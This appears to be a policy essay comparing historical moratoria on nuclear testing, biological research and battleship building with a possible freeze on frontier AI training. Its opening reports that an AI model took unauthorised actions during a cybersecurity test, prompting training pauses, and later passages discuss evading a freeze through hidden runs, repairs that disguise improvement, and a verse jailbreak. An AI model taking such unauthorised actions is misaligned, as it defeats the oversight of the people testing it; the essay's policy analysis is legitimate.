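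Anthropic's summer pause came before the delay it announced in November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The pause may have overlapped with OpenAI's first one, but each company decided separately.

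### Two ways to succeed or fail

The precedents differ in whether existing systems stayed in use and whether the participants kept to the halt, two questions that people who cite them often confuse. During the nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958, the American arsenal more than doubled, so existing systems stayed in use, but the halt collapsed after three years. The gain-of-function pause came closer to the opposite result. It lasted two years longer than planned, while NIH stopped some flu surveillance that the rules allowed.

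During OpenAI's September pause, the halt held and existing systems stayed in use, but the pause lasted only days. ChatGPT and the company's paid service for software developers kept running normally, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper.

A system can also stay in service without working. Corrosion had turned many of the Polaris warheads at sea into duds, so judging maintenance by the number deployed would have made it look more successful than it was.

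Good maintenance helps people who rely on existing systems, but it may not be enough to sustain a halt because it does little for people who want new ones. Even a perfectly maintained nuclear stockpile would not have satisfied those who pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy for tests of small battlefield weapons.

### Six possible explanations

Two conditions probably make it easier to keep existing systems in use:

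- People can use the systems without the halted step.
- Maintenance has its own methods and money.

Four others probably help a halt to last:

- People who lose work get something in return.
- Participants can see breaches.
- The leading party loses little by stopping.
- The halt is short or has a way out.

None of them holds across all the cases.

The American halt to nuclear test explosions since 1992 is the best example of stopping a step that users of the existing technology could do without. A warhead can stay on its missile for decades without anyone exploding another like it. But the pause on gain-of-function research disrupted flu surveillance that was exempt, which shows that an exemption may not protect existing work in practice. Officials who are unsure what a new rule covers may stop more than it requires.

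Stockpile stewardship, with its own experiments and budget, supports the condition on maintenance. The earlier moratorium is evidence against it, because weapons stayed in service for three years with no comparable programme, and some repairs waited until testing resumed. The length of the freeze probably explains the difference, because a government can put off a repair for three years much more easily than for thirty.

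In 1993, the weapons laboratories accepted money instead of tests, which is strong evidence that compensation works. But in 1958 the laboratories had plenty of other work, and Harold Brown of Livermore still advised the government to resume testing. Other work keeps staff employed, but it doesn't persuade someone who thinks the halted step is necessary. In 1974, biologists complied without compensation, presumably because they expected to lose only a few months.

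The main support for the idea that a freeze depends on breaches being visible is the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned only the tests that each side was confident it could detect. The recombinant DNA moratorium is a counterexample, because Western scientists apparently complied even though nobody inspected their laboratories.

Detecting another country's test did not automatically end a nuclear halt, either. The United States kept to its halts despite Soviet tests in 1958, a French one in 1960 and a Chinese one in 1993. When the first moratorium collapsed, the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. Detection seems to have mattered most beforehand, when governments were deciding which agreements they would risk signing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants something similar for AI companies, "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", instead of separate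 decisions to slow down.

The American lead in nuclear test data supports the idea that a halt lasts when the leader loses little by stopping. The recombinant DNA case is evidence against it, because Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed the request to stop even though they had a great deal to gain from continuing.

A leader can also reduce its losses by choosing when to stop. In 1958 the Soviet Union and the United States each completed a series of nuclear tests just before stopping. Anthropic had new models to sell during its November delay, whether or not it chose the date for a similar reason. OpenAI probably lost more than time in its September pause. 北京商报 reported that the company decided to abandon the training run in which the incident had occurred and start a new one.

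The recombinant DNA moratorium is the clearest example of a successful short halt with a means of ending it. The American halt on nuclear testing has lasted 34 years, so a halt doesn't have to be short to succeed. But it has also always had means of ending it, which successive presidents have chosen not to use.

The 1958 moratorium shows the disadvantage of a freeze that is easy to leave. Short pledges were easier to make, but they left the United States in an unclear position once they expired, similar to the confusion Brookings predicted at the end of a six-month AI pause.

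### Do temporary halts become permanent?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who opposed an indefinite AI pause, divided moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. The first group included the moratoria on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of lasting bans were the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which he linked to the 1963 treaty, and restrictions on human cloning and inherited changes to human genes.

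Barnett thought a temporary AI pause would probably be extended, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. He also pointed to Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government intended to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

Only the recombinant DNA moratorium fits this division neatly. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years, which is not quick. After Barnett wrote in 2023, the government suspended similar research again in 2025 and banned funding for some of it in 2026, so lifting a moratorium may not settle the matter.

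The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing fits less well because it collapsed before the 1963 treaty was agreed. The treaty was a new and narrower agreement, not the moratorium turned into law. It left underground testing legal, a concession that made agreement possible.

The American halt in nuclear testing since 1992 fits neither group. Congress intended the initial pause to last nine months, so the case supports Barnett's suspicion that temporary halts can persist. But the halt never became a permanent legal ban.

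The conditions for resuming work may be a better predictor of how long a halt lasts than the word "temporary". The organisers of both biological halts described in advance how people would decide what came next, and neither procedure required proof that the work was safe. If a halt does require such proof, Barnett's worry is much more plausible. His cloning examples add little about the continued use of existing systems, because no society depended on cloned people.

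### The battleship holiday of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty also stopped construction of new warships while governments still relied on old ones. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large fleets of new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and all three had reason to worry about the cost. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop building such ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

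The treaty named the ships that each country could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, "built or building", according to the official text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO 1924). The United States had to give up 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17, including some that existed only as plans. Unlike the halts in the table, the treaty therefore reduced the installed base as well as stopping additions to it. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two.

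The negotiators also limited how far navies could modernise the ships they kept. The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand allowed them to rebuild a retained ship only to defend it against air or submarine attack. They could add deck armour, or bulges on the hull to protect against torpedoes, provided that the ship's displacement rose by no more than 3,000 tons. With some exceptions for France and Italy, they couldn't change the side armour or the size or number of the main guns. Navies could therefore make an old battleship harder to sink but could do little to increase its firepower. None of the halts in the table distinguished so explicitly between upkeep and improvement.

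Competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that governments could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons. Cruisers could carry guns of up to eight inches, and navies raced to build them to both limits. Pen and Sword Books' *Warships After Washington* likewise describes how the ban on new battleships shifted the emphasis to large cruisers. Shipyards also converted some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which replaced the battleship as the most important warship in the Second World War.

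The treaty allowed navies to start replacing their older battleships in 1931, but in London in 1930 the parties extended the holiday by agreeing not to begin any replacements until after 1936. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* still let them replace ships lost by accident, and let France and Italy build ships they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. Japan and Italy had renounced the treaties by the mid-1930s. In 1935 France began a battleship that put it over its allowance for new construction, arguing that Britain had already undermined the system through a separate naval agreement with Germany. The Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936, and the navies went back to building bigger battleships.

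Existing battleships stayed in use, and the halt on building new ones lasted more than a decade before it failed. Both conditions for continued use were met, since crews could sail old battleships without new ones under construction and the treaty permitted some kinds of upgrades. Cruiser orders must also have reduced the halt's harm to shipyards.

The cases are only partly alike in the conditions attached to the halt. The U.S. Naval Institute says Britain and Japan welcomed the holiday in warship building but resisted the proposed 5:5:3 ratio of American, British and Japanese tonnage. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific. That agreement compensated a government, while the 1993 bargain compensated laboratories.

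Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, which made it easier to verify that countries weren't building them. A ship's exact weight was harder to verify. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers, for instance, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a thousand tons.

The Washington naval treaty is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a freeze must cause the leading party little loss. The United States had the industry to outbuild everyone else, so it appeared to give up the most. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, recognised that limits on both fleets could leave Japan facing a weaker American navy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. But Congress disliked the cost of the planned American fleet and might not have paid for all of it, so the United States gave up less than its shipbuilding capacity suggests.

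### Limits of the comparison

There are almost as many possible explanations as cases. When American testing stopped in 1992, the Cold War had just ended, the country had more test data than anyone else, and the weapons laboratories soon secured new funding. It is impossible to tell whether the halt would have lasted if any one of these had been missing. Comparing it with the 1958 moratorium, which had no stewardship programme, doesn't isolate the programme's effect, because the political conflict was also much worse in 1958.

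The cases are famous, which probably makes them unrepresentative. A call for a halt that everyone ignores rarely becomes a precedent. Thorsteinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI developers ignored the six-month pause proposed in 2023. The table includes only halts that began, so it can't show how hard it is to start one. Adding more failures like that would help show this. Some successes may also be missing, because a company that quietly postpones a dangerous product may leave no public record.

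Thorsteinson doubted that a voluntary AI moratorium would work, mainly because the biologists of 1974 had the advantages of a small community, a short wait and an expectation of resuming. He had not studied other voluntary halts in depth but expected them to support the same conclusion. The American testing moratorium complicates that expectation, since it has lasted for decades without a binding treaty. But it doesn't refute him, because a president can order three government laboratories to stop, while competing researchers have to restrain themselves.

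The cases also influenced one another. Clinton's 1995 safeguards revised those of 1963, so the two sets are similar partly because of copying and shouldn't count as two independent discoveries of what makes a halt work.

Assessments of a halt can also change over time. In early 1961, an observer could reasonably have called the nuclear moratorium a success, and in 2018 the gain-of-function pause appeared to be over.

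## Where the precedents fail for AI

Developers use released AI models to write code, run experiments and monitor training when they build the next models, so a training-only pause would leave in use one of the main tools of the work it was supposed to stop. By contrast, a stored nuclear warhead doesn't help anyone design a new one. The biological halts are a slightly closer precedent, because a frozen plasmid can be the starting material for a new experiment, although it can't plan the experiment or carry it out.

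### Models that help to build their successors

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

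Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

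By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day its research staff worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Running time is a poor guide to useful work, but success rates have risen too. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs models for users.

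People still decide what to work on, and they are still better at it than AI models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest the next step. A separate model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

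The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes ten months, and AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times faster. The other fifth still takes two months, so the project takes 2.8 months. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take two months. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

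During a freeze, researchers could use existing models to search for better algorithms and cleaner data, but they could not use what they found to build a stronger model that would speed up the next round of research. A freeze would interrupt the feedback that makes development accelerate, even if much of the research continued. The findings would still accumulate, and developers could apply them all at once when the freeze ended. Cheaper chips would make the resulting jump in capability larger. If the computation that a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, the same budget would buy sixteen times as much after a decade. Weapons designers had a smaller backlog of unapplied findings when nuclear testing resumed in 1961.

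The obvious response is to restrict the use of models for AI research as well as training. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research, and a freeze could make that wait indefinite while letting customers use the model for anything else. Inspectors could probably enforce this inside a few large companies, which keep records of what their agents do. Enforcing it on outside customers would be much harder, and inspectors would have hardly any chance of enforcing it on people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

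Better statistics would help inspectors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and outsiders track, among other things, the share of a developer's research budget spent on capital, such as computers, rather than labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first set of figures on the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. A sudden rise in automated research during a freeze would give inspectors a reason to visit, though it wouldn't show what the research was for.

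A more drastic response is to decide which models stay in service by how quickly a cheater could use them to develop a dangerous one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar measure, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The better the permitted models are at AI research, the less time a cheater would need. If that time were too short, pausing training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to withdraw the strongest models or cut the supply of chips.

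### Better results from an unchanged model

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard setup and 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A setup is the software around a model, and it can determine what information the model receives, which tools it can use and how much of its earlier work it can see.

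Suppose a freeze had begun when only the standard setup existed. Inspectors would have tested the model, recorded 70.3 per cent and let it stay in service. An engineer could then have written the adapted setup, and the same weights would have scored almost 30 points more without any training. The model may have had the ability all along, hidden by the standard setup, but the inspectors would still have approved it because of a score that understated what it could do. One test doesn't show how much adapted software helps with ordinary work, where the gains may be smaller.

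Developers can also spend more computation on each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, with no new pre-training. This post-training raised the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Having the trained model attempt each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent without further training.

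An earlier survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), covered such techniques, including teaching a model to use tools, writing better prompts and picking the best of several answers. It estimated how much training computation would have produced the same benefit as each technique. Most were equivalent to increasing training computation more than five times, and some to increasing it more than twenty times. These multiples are rough and apply to particular tasks, so one can't simply multiply them together.

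Nuclear weapons also improved without test explosions, but engineers had to modify each bomb by hand, while an AI company can give all its customers a better setup overnight.

These gains probably have limits. Extra attempts cost money and help less and less, and good software can't make up for every skill a model lacks. A regulator could therefore test each model with the best setup available, assume that someone will find a better one, and keep in service only models with a wide safety margin. It would also have to repeat the tests during the freeze. This would work much better if the freeze began well below the dangerous level than if it began just short of it.

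### When a repair is also training

Stockpile stewardship was possible because engineers could inspect a warhead and replace its parts without detonating it. But developers usually correct a fault in a model's weights by training the model further, which is a smaller version of what a freeze would stop.

OpenAI reports that between 20 July and 6 August, during its summer pause, most of the computing power it used for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. An observer who could see only the chips' activity would have seen reinforcement learning on the company's most capable models, and would have had to ask what it was for.

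A rule could limit the size of the training run, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which caps further training of an old model at about a thirtieth of the computation they estimate was used to train DeepSeek-V3. Judging by DeepSeek's later figures, the reinforcement learning described above took about 100,000 chip-hours, slightly under 4 per cent of the 2.8 million used for DeepSeek-V3 itself. Chips usually perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning, because they spend much of the time generating answers, so the run may well have fitted within the treaty's limit. An allowance big enough for serious repairs could have permitted one of the best-known jumps in ability of recent years.

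Another kind of rule would judge a change by its result. The Washington Naval Treaty let navies add deck armour to an old battleship but not bigger guns. A government could likewise approve a repair to a model if it reduced the fault and did not raise the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison but gives the recipe when a user asks for it in verse. The developer trains it on a few thousand such requests. Harmful answers fall from 40 per cent to 1 per cent, and its scores in biology and programming stay the same. Inspectors could easily approve this change. Now suppose the model keeps making mistakes in long tax calculations. More training fixes them, but it also makes the model better at any task with many steps, including planning a cyberattack. Under the rule, the developer would have to withdraw the fix, and accountants using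 the model would keep getting wrong results.

The tests would also miss abilities that nobody thought to examine, just as the weapons laboratories' estimates of uncertainty can't include errors that nobody has imagined. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a broad set of ability tests for a related purpose, lowering a limit on training computation as algorithms improve. They want a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise, and inspectors of repairs would need one for the same reason.

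Much maintenance doesn't require training the model. A developer can connect an old model to a search engine so it can look up this year's tax rates, or put a separate filter in front of it to block a newly discovered misuse. Ordinary software faults are even easier to fix. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one class of errors in customers' connections to its models by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

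These methods have gaps. Filters are usually trained models themselves, though much smaller ones, so a freeze would have to exempt them. A search engine that finds new tax rates will also find new papers on viruses. And if a model deceives its users or misunderstands its instructions, fixing it may require changing its weights.

A workable rule would probably require developers to try repairs outside the model first, then allow them a small amount of training, with tests before and after. Such a rule could permit most repairs but couldn't prevent all improvement, so governments would have to decide how much improvement they could tolerate over the length of the freeze.

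### What users can copy

A foreign weapons designer can learn very little from a warhead in its silo, but a rival AI developer can collect the answers of a model in service and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". It is unclear how much it has helped them. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

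Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best models that companies keep private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cyberattack and defence.

Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI, measured the gap between closed and downloadable models by asking people which of two models' answers they preferred. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best downloadable one by 3.3 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. At the ratings of the time, that lead means people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57 per cent of the time. Many users would hardly notice the gap, though it may matter more for difficult technical work than for the questions most people ask.

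How much copying would harm a freeze depends on which countries join. If every country stopped development, laggards could use distillation to approach the frozen frontier, but they would have trouble getting far beyond the models they copied. The leaders would lose some of their advantage, but the freeze would still serve most of its purpose. If China or another capable country stayed out, its companies could catch up by copying the released models and then keep developing more advanced ones. They would also have more to copy each year that the public could still use the released models.

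Companies can check who their customers are, limit how many answers each customer may collect, and offer their strongest models only to customers they trust. Restricting the strongest models conflicts with the promise that existing services will stay available. None of these measures affects a model that people have already downloaded.

Controls on chips are the better response to copying, because people still need chips to train a model on stolen answers or improve a downloaded one. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide register of AI chips, identity checks on people who buy computing power, and checks on where chips are after they are sold. But training a model on another model's answers (distillation) can take less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch, so more of it would fall below any given limit.

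### Detecting a training run

A training run, unlike a nuclear test, causes no tremor that could reveal it. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre that only runs existing models. Anthropic says training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anyone who trained a model secretly while others paused could take the lead.

OpenAI's own data suggest that an outsider monitoring electricity use could miss a large cut in AI development. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, its most capable, fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers moved the chips to other models, where work rose by 17.2 per cent, making up about 85 per cent of the loss. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

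Limits on computing power work best against large training runs. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, 160 H100 chips (twenty common eight-chip servers), worth about $5 million, would take about ten weeks to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which their treaty would ban training. A run a hundred times larger would need 16,000 chips, worth about $500 million, to finish in the same time. Inspectors using a register of chip sales would probably notice that 16,000 chips were missing, but they might easily miss 160. Developers could also do more with those 160 chips as algorithms improve.

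Governments could also build the limits into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that have a tamper-proof limit on how much they compute, chips that need a licence to keep running, and chips that can work together only in fixed groups. They acknowledge that some of these devices aren't ready. Installing them also wouldn't affect the many ordinary chips already in use.

Inspectors inside a company could learn what a training run was for by reading the plans, looking at the data and questioning the engineers. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. But inspectors can be limited in what they tell anyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the most thorough inspection so far. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from it, and removed most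 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on evidence it had to leave out.

Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that might speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, particularly during a race, and it would apply more strongly to inspectors from a rival country. An inspector who understands a training run well enough to judge it may also learn how to copy it. A treaty could have inspectors report only whether a company had followed the rules, but governments would then have to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence. They already do this in part with seismic data, though any country with its own instruments can check those conclusions.

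The two methods would catch different breaches.

| Breach | Limits and records of computing power | Inspectors inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| A very large run in a declared data centre | Likely to detect it | Likely to detect it |
| Many small runs, each under the limit | Likely to miss them | Could notice that they belong to one project |
| Improvement disguised as repair | Could measure the run but not its purpose | Could check the data and the results |
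| Released models used for forbidden research | Likely to miss it | Could check records and question staff |
| A run in a secret data centre | Could notice missing chips | Would miss it unless an employee told them |

A freeze would need both. Small secret runs would still be hard to find, so the agreement would have to keep the permitted level low enough that a small run couldn't do much harm. Anthropic points out that weapons inspection systems, such as those under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the trust they required took decades to build. It doubts there will be that much time for AI.

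### Could governments pay companies to stop?

The American weapons laboratories accepted money instead of tests in 1993. Their only customer wanted its existing weapons to keep working, so it could pay the laboratories for maintenance and still get most of what it needed.

Investors in AI companies are paying for growth. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for an industry-wide pause in June 2026. A payment the size of the laboratories' $3.6 billion a year would be less than half of one per cent of that value, and Anthropic is only one of several such companies. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal that a long freeze would probably put out of reach.

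The companies are also spending heavily to develop new models faster. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and the top tenth by usage were each using more than $7,000 worth. By November, some were using up to $23,000 worth, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A company forbidden to develop new models would have to find another use for that money.

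The commercial case for a freeze is better than these figures suggest, if the freeze binds every company. Much of the pressure to train a new model comes from the fear that a rival will release one first. If no company could train a new model, each would save the cost of its next large run and keep selling its existing models. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If one company stopped alone, it would mostly change who was in front, as Anthropic said in June.

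Anthropic's staff also have more ideas for using existing models than they can pursue. Within weeks of starting to search important software for security holes, Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious ones, faster than people could repair them. The company expects today's models to bring major changes even if they never improve. A freeze would let companies keep doing business with these models, which is a form of compensation that no government has to pay for.

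Continued use of existing models would compensate the whole economy more than the leading developers. As rivals caught up with the frozen frontier, customers could choose among several equally good models, and prices would fall. The companies that had spent the most on reaching the frontier would then have the most to gain from ending the freeze. Governments could pay them for safety research, as they paid the nuclear weapons laboratories for stockpile stewardship, but a payment large enough to replace the growth several such companies had hoped for would be hard to get through any legislature. An AI freeze would probably have to rely more on a legal ban on training than the 1993 nuclear freeze relied on a legal ban on testing.

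### Where AI is easier to freeze

The materials in a warhead decay, but model weights stay the same as long as someone keeps a good copy. A model's margin, in the weapons laboratories' sense, can still shrink when attackers discover new tricks or the facts the model has learned go out of date.

Developers can also test an old model directly, which weapons scientists can't do with a whole warhead during a halt in testing. A company can run its model on a million questions a day without using it up. Much of the cost and uncertainty of stewardship comes from being unable to test the whole weapon, a limit that wouldn't apply to a frozen model.

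Every copy of a model is exact. An inspector can calculate a short digital fingerprint from the model's file and compare it with the registered one, and changing a single number in the file would alter the fingerprint. If companies let inspectors do this on the machines that serve customers, the inspectors could confirm that nobody had replaced the frozen model with a better one. The check wouldn't reveal changes to the software around the model, so that software would have to be registered too.

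Because copies of an AI model are identical, a fault in one is present in all of them. The United States took a milder form of this risk when it reduced its nuclear arsenal to seven main types of warhead. A company can fix a model faster than a government can fix its warheads, by copying a repaired file to every machine the company controls. But copying also means that no government can recall a model's weights once a thief or a developer has put them on the internet.

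Few organisations can build the most capable models. The top tier in Stanford HAI's March 2026 comparison was Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Four are American and two are Chinese, so an agreement between two governments could reach all six, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty needs 44 ratifications. But the number of capable AI developers would grow during a long freeze, as chips became cheaper and knowledge spread.

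A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features of the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Several countries can supply parts for uranium centrifuges, but only ASML can supply these machines, and anyone trying to evade a freeze would find it very hard to build one in secret. Governments that controlled ASML's sales could slow the growth of computing power everywhere.

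Governments couldn't shut off the supply of AI chips if they wanted existing models to stay in use. Chips fail, and data centres need replacements to keep serving customers, much as warheads need fresh tritium. But tritium only keeps a warhead working, while a replacement AI chip can also train a new model. Governments would have to let through enough chips for maintenance and then monitor how people used them.
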